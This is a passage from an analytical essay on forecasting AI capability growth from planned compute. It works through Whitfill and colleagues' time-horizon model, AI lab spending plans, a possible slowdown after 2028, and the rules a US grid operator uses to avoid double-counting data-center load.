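The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so γ × (1 + λ/β) must have been roughly constant. A forecaster can calculate it by dividing one rate by the other. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute for 2018–2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. On a log scale, this compute rose almost exactly as fast as the horizon of OpenAI's models, so the ratio is about 1.

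The ratio is 1 if γ is 0.5 and λ/β is 1, but also if γ is 0.8 and λ/β is 0.25. Larger training runs account directly for half of the growth in the first case and 80% in the second, yet the forecast is the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress in an appendix, at 3.5× a year with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. The wide interval does not affect the forecast, because the forecast does not use this estimate.

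In the running example, the same substitution multiplies the trend of 14 ECI points a year by the ratio of planned compute growth to the compute growth built into the trend, with both measured on a log scale.

| Growth in compute per year | Surprise rule, with algorithmic progress fixed | Planned growth substituted for 5× |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.0 points | 0 points |
| 2.2× (half of 5× on a log scale) | 10.5 | 7.0 |
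| 5× | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 8× | 16.0 | 18.1 |

Substitution is the same as setting k to 20 in the surprise rule. That value was too high when algorithms improved at their own pace, but it is correct if their progress depends entirely on compute. It applies only to lasting growth in all R&D compute, so a single 8× run with the usual experiments would add less than the table suggests. The zero in the first row is also too low for the first year or so, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips would still find some improvements.

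The method does not account for research labor. If AI systems became good enough at research to improve algorithms rapidly on a fixed number of chips, capability could accelerate without growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes such a software-only acceleration and would become inaccurate if one began.

Another version of the model includes human researchers' contribution to algorithmic progress. It assumes that labor has about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third, and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slowed along with compute, the reduction would be close to 50%.

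### A case in which compute growth halves

If compute grows 2× a year instead of 4×, it doubles once a year rather than twice, so growth on a log scale halves. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14.

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. A working month is about 160 hours, so the 50% horizon would have to double 3.3 more times to reach a month, and the 80% horizon 6.3 more times.

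| Milestone | Old trend continues | Growth halves now | Growth halves in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% | 23 months | 47 months | 35 months |
| One-month tasks at 80% | 44 months | 89 months | 77 months |

If the slowdown starts in a year, it delays the first milestone by about 11 months and the second by 32. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon still has most of the distance to go when growth slows, whereas the 50% horizon has already covered half. Delays are therefore longer for harder milestones, so any forecast of a one-year delay needs to specify the milestone.

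Economists call this kind of calculation a conditional forecast. For example, a central bank can fit a statistical model to past interest rates, inflation and output, fix a future path for interest rates, and calculate the inflation and output that would go with it. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1999) sets out a general method that can impose an exact path or a range and allows for uncertainty in the fitted model. For AI, the forecaster fixes the path of compute and calculates the horizon. This prevents double counting because each future year has only one figure for compute, the planned one.

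However, the right forecast can depend on why compute departs from its trend. A company may cut spending because its latest models disappointed investors, which would itself be a bad sign for capability. Or it may need less compute because it has found a better method, as OpenAI had before GPT-5. Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives the same answer in both cases.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

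If the model is right, γ should be the same for small and large training runs. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, comparing models within each family as Ho and colleagues did. If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against training compute, both on log scales, should show a straight line with slope γ for each family, so the two lines should be parallel.

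The researchers measured Llama's horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted one common slope to the resulting 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The common slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The points level off for the largest models, which have shorter horizons than the line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size and did not get the full benefit of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could reach the same prediction error if model size and data were ideally balanced. The R² rose to 0.949, and the slope was about 0.45,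 so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Some flattening remained. A curve in which γ falls as compute grows fitted only slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972 and an extra parameter, but the choice changes the forecast a lot. The expected slowdown in compute delays one-week tasks by two years with the straight line and by seven with the curve.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but its 30 points come from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence "broadly consistent with the theory" but not decisive. The test also covers only the first step of the derivation, because algorithms do not change within a family. The claim that algorithmic progress follows experimental compute remains an assumption, and the method depends on it more than on the straight-line fit.

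### One-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow at the same rate as in 2029–2030.

On these projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. The trend already assumes growth at about the old rate, so including the hundreds of billions of dollars in planned servers adds almost nothing to the forecast before 2028 and lowers it afterward.

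In the model, AI systems can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative and built a web calculator where users can enter a different compute path.

### OpenAI's larger plans

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans several times. In September 2025 it expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes an increase in the compute budget in July 2026. A presentation from that month put the budget at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). These totals are not fully comparable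 because the first covers only rented servers, while the last also includes other infrastructure and covers 2026–2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

A larger total does not necessarily mean faster growth. $856 billion is about 43% more than $600 billion. If OpenAI spent 43% more in every year of the plan, the horizon given by the formula would be 43% longer but would grow at the same rate as before. A 43% gain is about half a doubling, or between three and four months of progress at the old pace.

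The yearly figures matter more. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts training spending in the early 2026 plan at $32 billion for 2026, about $65 billion for 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. A press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* gives just over $25 billion for 2026, $121 billion for 2028, slightly more for 2029 and less than $100 billion for 2030 (the blog prints "million"). With The Decoder's figure for 2026, the five years add up to almost exactly $440 billion, so the two reports probably describe the same plan.

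The table below assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year and that the horizon grows as fast as compute. The first row starts from the $9 billion that Epoch AI projected for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, which may not cover exactly the same costs.

| Year | Planned spending | Growth in operations | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $32 billion | 5.0× | 5 months |
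| 2027 | $65 billion | 2.8× | 8 months |
| 2028 | $121 billion | 2.6× | 9 months |
| 2029 | slightly over $121 billion | 1.4× | about 2 years |
| 2030 | under $100 billion | under 1.2× | nearly 5 years or more |

Under the larger plan, growth comes earlier but still slows sharply after 2028. Between 2025 and 2030 the horizon would grow about 60-fold, compared with about 380-fold if it kept doubling every seven months.

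The July plan may have delayed the slowdown. If half of the extra $256 billion went to research, split equally between 2029 and 2030, operations would grow about 2.1× in 2029 instead of 1.4×, and the horizon would double in 11 months instead of about two years. Growth in operations would then fall to 1.2× in 2030.

There are good reasons not to take the last two years of the plan literally. In the early-2026 version, OpenAI also expected its first positive cash flow, $39 billion, in 2030, so the drop in training costs may have more to do with showing investors a profit than with any limit on compute. Projections for distant years also change quickly. The Decoder lists successive forecasts of OpenAI's 2028 cash burn, which rose from about $11 billion in early 2025 to $47 billion that autumn and $85 billion in early 2026.

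Anthropic's projections became outdated even faster. Instapundit reported that the company expected its training costs to pass $30 billion in 2029. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. R&D took about two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If that share held, Anthropic was already spending about $26 billion a year on R&D compute, so a conditional forecast based on its old plan would have assumed far too little compute.

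### Horizons that grew faster than compute

The formula can also be tested on past growth. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose about 1.8-fold in 2025. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as many operations as the year before, R&D compute grew about 2.5-fold, and the formula predicts that the horizon doubled every nine months. If R&D compute grew as fast as OpenAI's total computing capacity, about fourfold a year, the predicted doubling time is six months. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled every 135 days in 2025, or about every four and a half months. The comparison is rough because his estimate covers the best models from any company, but the horizon seems to have grown faster than the formula predicts.

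Training compute makes the gap harder to explain. GPT-5 probably used less of it than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's R&D compute grew. The formula uses R&D compute, so this does not contradict it directly. However, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β, which means growth in training compute directly produces about half of the growth in the horizon. If training compute stood still for a year while experiments grew as usual, horizon growth should have fallen by about half, but it rose.

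The formula appears to fit Anthropic's figures better, but it may miss the reason the company's rate of progress changed. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.9 billion a year later. That is about 4.9-fold in dollars and perhaps 7-fold in operations, for which the formula gives a doubling time of a little over four months, close to recent estimates of the actual pace. But Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about 4× a year since 2023, and METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the company's recent speed-up.

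Research by AI systems could be the missing cause. This research also needs chips, so a slowdown in compute would limit it too, but each chip can support more of it as models and software improve. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×.

In the version of the model that includes labor, the horizon's doubling time would fall from seven months to about five and a half if research labor grew 4.6× a year instead of 1.6×. For it to fall to four months, research labor would have to grow about 35× a year. AI labor could thus explain roughly a third of the acceleration, though the model's weights come from estimates for human staff at OpenAI. The switch to reasoning training probably explains much of the rest.

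A forecaster could instead calculate the ratio from recent data only. With Greenblatt's 135 days and compute growth of 2.5× to 4× a year, it is between about 1.3 and 2.0 instead of 1. If compute growth later fell to 1.4× a year, the horizon would then double every 12 to 19 months instead of every 25, which is still a slowdown but a much milder one. Using the recent ratio means assuming that methods as productive as reasoning training will keep arriving, while the long-run ratio averages over years that had no such gain. It seems best to calculate the forecast with both.

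### A slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, expected compute growth to slow at about the same time as Whitfill and colleagues did, but he based this on the cost of the largest training systems. GPT-4's system in 2022 had about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while the Abilene site was due to have 400,000–500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips in 2026. That would be a 160-fold increase in computing power in four years, or about 3.55× a year.

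Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Nesov estimated that the Abilene system would cost $22–28 billion and that a 2028 system on the same trend would cost $140 billion, which he considered borderline plausible. By 2030 the cost would be $770 billion, which he thought companies probably could not raise unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as computing gets cheaper, at about 1.4× a year. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

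In the formula, a drop in compute growth from 3.55× to 1.4× a year lengthens the horizon's doubling time almost fourfold, from seven months to 26. A commenter on Nesov's post expected a smaller drop because chip supply would keep growing. With 1.3× a year from chip production and 1.2× from better hardware, compute would grow 1.56× a year and the horizon would double every 20 months.

The two forecasts of a slowdown are not fully independent, because OpenAI's plan presumably reflects what the company thinks it can finance. Nesov's estimate for 2026, that the Abilene system could train a model with about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, also looks high for an actual run. GPT-6 Astra's run probably used about a quarter of that or less, unless it lasted much longer than GPT-4.5's.

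Financing has been easier to get than Nesov's argument might suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest labs. Anthropic's five largest compute deals with published amounts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized mid-2026 revenue, so the expansion depends on sales continuing to grow fast.

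Labs can also grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together went from 20–30% of the total to all of it, their compute would increase by a factor of three to five beyond the growth in supply. After that they could grow only as fast as supply, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues could not speed up much without dramatic economic changes. At the current 2.5× annual growth in chip sales, the horizon would double every nine months, a much milder slowdown than Nesov's. His 1.4× requires investment in chips to level off too. The long lead times of very large data centers and chip factories could slow growth further.

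Another commenter on Nesov's post agreed that compute growth would slow but thought that capability growth would slow only after a delay, because companies need time to learn to use much larger systems and researchers can keep finding improvements with the chips they have. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter expected progress to become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032. Whitfill and colleagues leave such delays out. In their forecast, the old trend reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029, so with a delay of two or three years, the compute slowdown could come too late to affect that milestone.

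## Adding announced projects to a baseline: rules from electricity forecasting

Putting planned compute into a capability trend works best if compute drives nearly all of the trend. A forecaster can instead remove the effect of past projects from the historical data, extend what remains as a baseline, and add the planned projects in full. Electricity forecasters have written detailed rules for this second method. They faced the same accounting problem with new data centers, because their trends already included the growth of older ones.

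PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, runs a grid that covers 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. It forecasts each season's peak load, the most electricity customers will use at one time, for the next 20 years. PJM uses the forecast to plan power lines and decide how much to buy in its capacity auctions, in which power plants commit to being available in a later year.

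The baseline comes from a statistical model of each grid zone that relates past hourly load to the weather, the calendar, the economy, and the number and efficiency of appliances and other equipment. The model can predict the demand from new homes and offices, but a data center uses a lot of power and employs few people, so it barely shows up in economic data.

### From a utility's request to the forecast

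PJM (2026) describes its procedure for announced projects in Attachment B of Manual 19, whose current revision took effect on 30 June 2026. PJM identifies a project, verifies it, and checks whether the baseline already includes it. It then removes any past effect of the project from the historical data and adds the project's expected load.

PJM has no waiting list of its own for new large customers, so it relies on utilities to identify projects (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). Each July it asks them to report load changes of 50 MW or more, up or down, that PJM may not know about. For each project, they report the owner, location, permit status, expected load over time, and what the customer has signed or paid.

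Developers often apply in several places but build in only one, so utilities must ask whether a request without a binding commitment duplicates another. If they get no answer, PJM assumes that it does. If a developer wants one 300 MW data center and has applied at three sites, PJM would count roughly 100 MW at each. If the utility cannot say how many sites and megawatts are involved, PJM excludes the possible duplicate from its count.

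To verify a request, PJM looks for public confirmation and checks that the utility has changed its financial plans. It may also hire a consultant to make an independent forecast with an uncertainty range. If the utility's total is within that range, PJM averages it with the consultant's central figure. If the total is above the range, PJM discards it. PJM can also include feedback from state regulators in the average. Suppose the consultant expects 8 GW, with a range from 6 to 10. A utility that asks for 9.8 GW gets 8.9, while one that asks for 10.2 GW gets only 8. The rule penalizes exaggeration, but it also lets a utility whose request is just above the range get a higher forecast by asking for slightly less.

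PJM next checks for double counting. It can ask the company that supplies its economic forecast whether that forecast already reflects the project. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) lists several requests that failed this check. The utility Duke wanted an adjustment for new manufacturing, but PJM refused because the industrial growth in its model would already capture it. PJM left out an electric-vehicle battery plant in the Chicago utility's zone for the same reason, and neither decision depended on whether the factories would open.

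Data centers pass the check, but the load history already includes the older ones. PJM therefore subtracts their past use from both the zone's hourly load and the monthly data on electricity sales to businesses, because its model uses both (Mooney, 2026, *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*). It then adds the full load it expects from all data centers, old and new.

*Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) gives a small numerical example. Data centers use no power in 2021, then 10, 30, 60 and 100 units in the next four years. A straight line fitted to those five values reaches 115 in 2026 and rises by 25 a year.

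| Data-center load | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected | 150 | 280 | 550 |
| Already in the trend | 115 | 165 | 240 |
| Above the trend | 35 | 115 | 310 |

For 2031, PJM can remove data centers from the load history, extend the rest and add 550 units. It gets the same total if it leaves them in, extends the full history and adds 310. A forecaster who leaves them in and adds 550 counts 240 units twice, because the extended history already includes them.

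The last row, which PJM calls the amount "above embedded", is the electricity equivalent of the surprise. It needs no *k*, because each megawatt of data-center load adds a megawatt to the total.

### The plant that closed

Removing a customer from the history can also distort the baseline. An earlier edition of the manual, PJM (2021), describes a utility that was about to lose an industrial plant with a peak load of about 500 MW. The economic forecast did not reflect the closure, so PJM had to lower the zone's load forecast.

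PJM refitted its model without the plant's past load and compared the result with the original forecast. In the first year the difference was a reasonable 370 MW. But it shrank quickly and eventually changed sign, so the model seemed to predict that the zone would use more electricity without the plant than with it.

PJM then tried a simpler calculation, averaging the plant's daily peaks over the period the model was based on. The average was 369 MW, almost exactly the first-year difference, so PJM lowered the zone's forecast by 370 MW. Subtracting the plant's highest load, 500 MW, would have lowered the forecast too much.

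The manual does not explain why the refitted model failed, but a small change in the growth rate would be enough. Suppose a zone uses 5,000 MW with the plant and 4,630 MW without it. If load grows 1% a year in the original model and 2% in the refitted one, the forecast without the plant overtakes the forecast with it in the eighth year. This could happen if the plant's load had stayed flat while the rest of the zone grew. A forecaster who removes a project should therefore check how much the baseline's growth rate changes, and use a direct estimate of the project's effect if the change makes no sense.

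### How firm a project has to be

PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation*, published in July 2025 in time for the 2026 forecast, sets different standards of evidence for different years.

| When the load comes online | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | A binding commitment by the customer, or a utility's commitment to build the connection | Eligible for inclusion |
| In 3 to 8 years | Milestones such as control of the site, deposits or equipment orders | Discounted by the utility's documented probability, or by 50% if it has none |
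| After 8 years | No specific projects expected | Utilities may extrapolate but must explain how |

PJM also converts the capacity a customer requests into an expected load, because data centers rarely use all the power they reserve and take time to fill with equipment. For the 2026 forecast, PJM assumed that a site would use 70% of its requested capacity and take at least three years to reach that level, unless the utility had data to support other figures.

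A campus that requests 1,000 MW would count for 700 MW at most. If its load grows in equal steps, it would count for 233 MW in the first year, 467 in the second and 700 in the third. A campus opening in 2030 with only the default 50% chance of being built would count for 117, 233 and 350 MW. If the same campus planned to open in 2028 without a binding commitment, PJM would leave it out for at least the first two years.

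The document gives no data to support the 50%, so it is a convention and not a measured completion rate. Mooney notes in the list of adjustments that some utilities had already halved their uncertain requests, and PJM took care not to halve those again.

The June 2026 revision of the manual tightens the financial requirements. To count in years covered by a capacity auction, a project must now have both a financial commitment, such as collateral or investment in infrastructure, and either a binding agreement or a long-term supply of power.

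### A lower forecast until 2032 and a higher one later

The 2026 forecast was a hard test for these rules because the utilities' requests were so large. *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, counted requests for 32 GW of large loads for 2028 and 60 GW for 2030, compared with 19 GW and 33 GW in PJM's previous forecast. The office, which represents utility customers in Maryland, wrote to PJM's board in October 2025 to argue that the requests were not credible.

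The 60 GW exceeded the data center growth that several forecasters, including the Department of Energy, expected for the entire country. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, the load for 2028 alone would require around $1 trillion of investment. Five leading companies were on track to spend $325 billion on data centers nationwide in 2025, so meeting that load would take about three years of their spending at that rate, all of it in PJM's area.

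The office also blamed duplicate applications, inconsistent standards and the incentives of utilities, which earn more when they build more power lines. Its best evidence came from Ohio, where the utility AEP's list of requests reportedly fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after it began to require larger financial commitments from data centers. This suggests that many of the original requests were speculative, although some developers may have moved serious projects elsewhere.

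The office was too harsh in comparing PJM's share of data centers with its share of the American population, about 20%. Mooney put PJM's share of existing data centers at about 40%. Even with that higher share, PJM concluded that national forecasts supported growth of at most about 30 GW in its area between 2025 and 2030, and it scaled down the uncertain requests to fit.

In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast of the summer 2027 peak from about 164 GW to about 160 GW, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). In its forecast report, PJM (2026) attributed the lower figures through 2032 partly to the new rule on binding commitments.

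That headline overstates AI's role in the 1.6% cut to the summer 2026 forecast. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* attributes 0.7 percentage points of the cut to large loads, 0.5 to a revised economic outlook and 0.1 to electric vehicles. The forecast peak for 2040 is about 18.6 GW higher than in the previous forecast. Stricter screening for the near term is compatible with a higher forecast for later years, for which PJM also accepts less certain projects.

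The rules have had only a weak test so far. PJM now compares its past forecasts with metered load every spring, and PJM (2026) covers the July 2025 peak. In the four zones with published measurements, the forecast from early 2025 was 7,566 MW and the actual load was 8,167 MW, about 8% more. The forecast was only about six months old, and most of those data centers were probably already running, so this result doesn't show that PJM's figures for 2030 are also too low.

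The dispute has continued under the June rules. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from*, reports that in November 2026 consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to postpone the December capacity auction until it removes data centers from the forecast. They said that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

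### Savings that California counted twice

California's forecasters face the same problem with projects that reduce demand. The California Energy Commission separates committed savings from less certain ones (Rogers and Muhammad, 2025, *Committed Energy Efficiency Savings*). Its baseline includes committed savings, which come from building codes, laws and utility programs with firm funding and verifiable results. It puts the less certain savings, called "additional achievable" savings, in separate scenarios.

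A project being committed doesn't necessarily mean a forecaster should add it to the baseline. In California, the baseline already includes committed projects, so adding them would count them twice. PJM's refusal to add Duke's factories also shows that whether a project is firm is a separate question from whether the baseline already counts it.

In 2025 the commission found that it had counted some committed savings twice. A state database included savings credited to programs that promote stricter building codes and appliance standards, but the commission's sector models already included the effects of those codes and standards. The commission removed the duplicates from the data for 2016–2024.

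The correction lowered demand growth even though it removed savings from the forecast. The commission calibrates its forecast so that only the yearly percentage changes in savings affect it. Old savings fade over time, which brings some demand back. Without the duplicates, the savings fade more slowly, so the demand that returns by 2035 is 2.1% of forecast sales instead of 3.9%.

### Applying the procedure to AI

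None of these electricity sources discusses AI capability, so the adaptation below is the author's own. In the running example, removing the effect of larger runs leaves a baseline of 7 ECI points a year, and the planned 8× run adds its full effect of 9 points, for a total of 16. The surprise rule also gives 16, just as PJM's two routes give the same result as each other.

The forecaster has to use the same *k* to remove the old runs and to add the new one. If *k* is 10 in both steps, the result is 16. If the forecaster removes past compute at 10 points per tenfold increase but adds the new run at 20, the result is 25, which is worse than the naive method's 23.

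As with California's correction, removing a double count from past growth can raise the forecast. Suppose a forecaster credits algorithms with 3× a year, but a factor of 1.5 of that is better chip utilization, which the training compute figures already include. Algorithmic progress is then only 2×, so the same 14 points came from less total growth in effective compute. That raises *k* from 11.9 to 14, and the 8× run adds 2.9 points instead of 2.4.

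PJM's screening rules transfer fairly well to AI training runs. For the coming year, a forecaster could count a run only if its cluster is operating or training has started. The forecaster could then discount projects one to three years away and extrapolate beyond that. These periods are shorter than PJM's because few AI companies have specific training runs planned more than three years ahead. Where PJM converts requested capacity to expected load, the forecaster would convert announced chips to the number that one run will use.

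The check against the baseline also applies to AI training runs. An ordinary run is like Duke's factories because a forecast that extends the full trend already includes it. Reasoning training in 2024 was more like the first data centers, because the earlier trend contained nothing similar.

#### No meter on past runs

The main difficulty is removing the effect of past training runs from the historical trend. PJM can subtract data centers from its history because utilities meter their electricity use. Nobody directly measures how much a training run contributes to an ECI score, and outsiders have only rough estimates of both the run's compute and *k*.

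For its 2024 forecast, PJM lacked hourly records of existing data centers in a New Jersey zone, so it could not remove them from the history. PJM notes that its report for that year showed only the additional load. An AI forecaster has the same problem with every lab, which is a good reason to estimate the surprise directly instead of trying to construct a history without large runs.

#### A trend made entirely of projects

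In July 2025, the data centers that PJM measured used about 5% of its peak load, so removing them left a baseline of about 95%. The ECI trend since September 2024 consists of 13 record-setting models, all from training runs, so removing those models would leave no data for a baseline.

Removing a single model causes a milder form of the problem PJM had with the closed plant. If the 13 models were evenly spaced and the last was 3 points above the fitted line, removing it would lower the trend by about 0.9 points a year, nearly half of the 2 points at stake in the 8× run.

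Probabilities are also harder to use when there are few projects. If PJM has 100 independent projects of equal size, each with a 50% chance of going ahead, it can expect about 50 to do so and will seldom be off by more than 10. The earlier forecast of 14.3 points, for a single training run with a 60% chance, is an average of 16.0 if the run happens and 11.8 if it doesn't, and it isn't especially close to either. A forecaster should report both outcomes along with the average.

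#### The best model instead of the total

Electricity loads add up. If three data centers each use 100 MW, the grid has to supply 300 MW. The ECI trend follows only the best model at each date, so the gains of different labs do not add up in this way.

Suppose three labs have models at 160, 158 and 155 points, and their next runs are expected to add 14, 15 and 16. The new models would score 174, 173 and 171. The gains total 45 points, but the record rises by only 14. If the leading lab's run fails, the record still rises by 13, because the second lab's model scores 173. How much each run adds to the record therefore depends on how the others turn out.

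Competition can raise the expected record even when no lab is expected to do better than the rest. If two labs' scores have the same average and independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the higher score will be 2.3 points above that average, on average. A third equal lab adds another 1.1 points. But past records were also set by competing labs, so the trend already includes the effect of the usual number of contenders. Competition moves the expected record off the trend only if that number changes, and an additional lab raises the record once without changing the yearly rate.

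PJM's procedure is therefore more useful for forecasting a lab's compute than its capability, because chips and megawatts can be summed across projects and satellite images and filings reveal some of them. Suppose a lab uses 2 GW and has another 1 GW nearly finished, with chips and a power connection secured. It has also announced 2 GW more for the same year but has no binding contracts for it. Counting every announcement gives 5 GW, or 2.5 times the current level. Counting only firm capacity gives 3 GW, or 1.5 times. The forecaster can use the firm figure in the surprise rule after adjusting it for better chips and for the share that goes to training.

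## Combining the two forecasts and testing the result

A forecaster can also make one forecast of the whole year's gain from the trend and another from the list of projects, then average the two. The average lies between the two forecasts, so it doesn't count an ordinary year's compute growth twice. The trend forecast has to leave out any increase the surprise rule made for an announced run, because averaging it with a project forecast that includes the same run would give the announcement too much influence.

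Suppose the ECI trend gives 14 points for the coming year, with a standard deviation of 4, and a pipeline forecast gives 18, with a standard deviation of 6. About two thirds of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the forecast. A simple average would be 16, but the trend forecast has the smaller standard deviation, so it is usually closer to the truth and should get more weight.

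### How much weight each forecast gets

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, gave the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. In this case the trend's weight is:

**w = (P² − r × T × P) ÷ (T² + P² − 2 × r × T × P)**

T and P are the standard deviations of the trend and pipeline forecasts, and r is the correlation between their errors. The pipeline forecast gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The formula assumes that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low.

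A correlation of 0 between the forecasts' errors means that knowing the trend forecast was too low doesn't help predict whether the pipeline forecast was too low as well. A correlation close to 1 means the two forecasts are nearly always wrong in the same direction, with large errors in the same years.

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the trend | Combined forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
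| 0 | 69% | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined forecast in the top row is more accurate than either original. At a correlation of 0.6, almost all of this benefit is gone. The errors are then equivalent to a common error of 3.8 points plus separate errors of 1.3 points for the trend and 4.6 for the pipeline. Averaging can reduce only the separate errors, and the trend's is already small.

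At a correlation of 0.67 (4 ÷ 6), the pipeline forecast's error is the trend's error plus extra noise, so the pipeline forecast adds nothing. Above 0.67, the formula gives the pipeline a negative weight, and the combined forecast is lower than both of the original forecasts. This makes sense mathematically, because a high pipeline forecast then suggests that both are too high. But it requires knowing the correlation very precisely, and a forecaster would do better to cap the trend's weight at 100%.

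Equal weights are a common shortcut. If the two forecasts' errors are independent, equal weights raise the standard deviation only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation is 4.5, which is higher than for the trend forecast alone.

### Errors that both forecasts share

In AI the correlation is probably high, because past scores produce the trend line and are also the main evidence for k. Both methods can also miss the same change, and neither would have predicted the recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Few people seem to have anticipated it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year.

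Collecting more forecasts doesn't help much if they share their errors. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that *n* equally accurate sources, with the same correlation r between the errors of each pair, are worth only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, two sources are worth 1.25 independent ones, five are worth about 1.5, and no number is worth more than 1.67.

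Forecasters' general outlook can produce this kind of correlation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. Ten forecasts from one of these groups therefore provide much less information than ten independent ones.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had to judge how much weight to give agreement between forecasts. The group forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It now makes this forecast in three ways, using time horizons, company revenue, and the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

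The speed-up method uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI makes coding 2× as fast today, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20× speed-up. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because they had done so independently. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would imply, which is a safeguard. But the full versions of all three use the same model of growth in effective compute. One of his co-forecasters said the model's input data had not been updated since December and that he now expected more spending on AI. If he is right about spending, all three dates could be too late for the same reason.

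An error in the shared model can also affect several dates at once, and the August update removed one such error. An earlier approximation treated today's progress as the work of human researchers alone, while the forecast included help from AI. The model would then have underestimated how much effective compute growth lay behind recent gains, and its dates would have been too early. Adding AI assistance to a trend that already includes some of it causes the same double counting.

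If the correlation between the three methods were 0.6, they would be worth about 1.4 independent ones. Kokotajlo also mentions a fourth method, which compares the actual pace of events with *AI 2027* and stretches the scenario's dates to match. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the fourth method starts from Kokotajlo's own earlier forecast, although the measured pace is new evidence. Kokotajlo moved his date only one month earlier because of this method, which seems suitably small.

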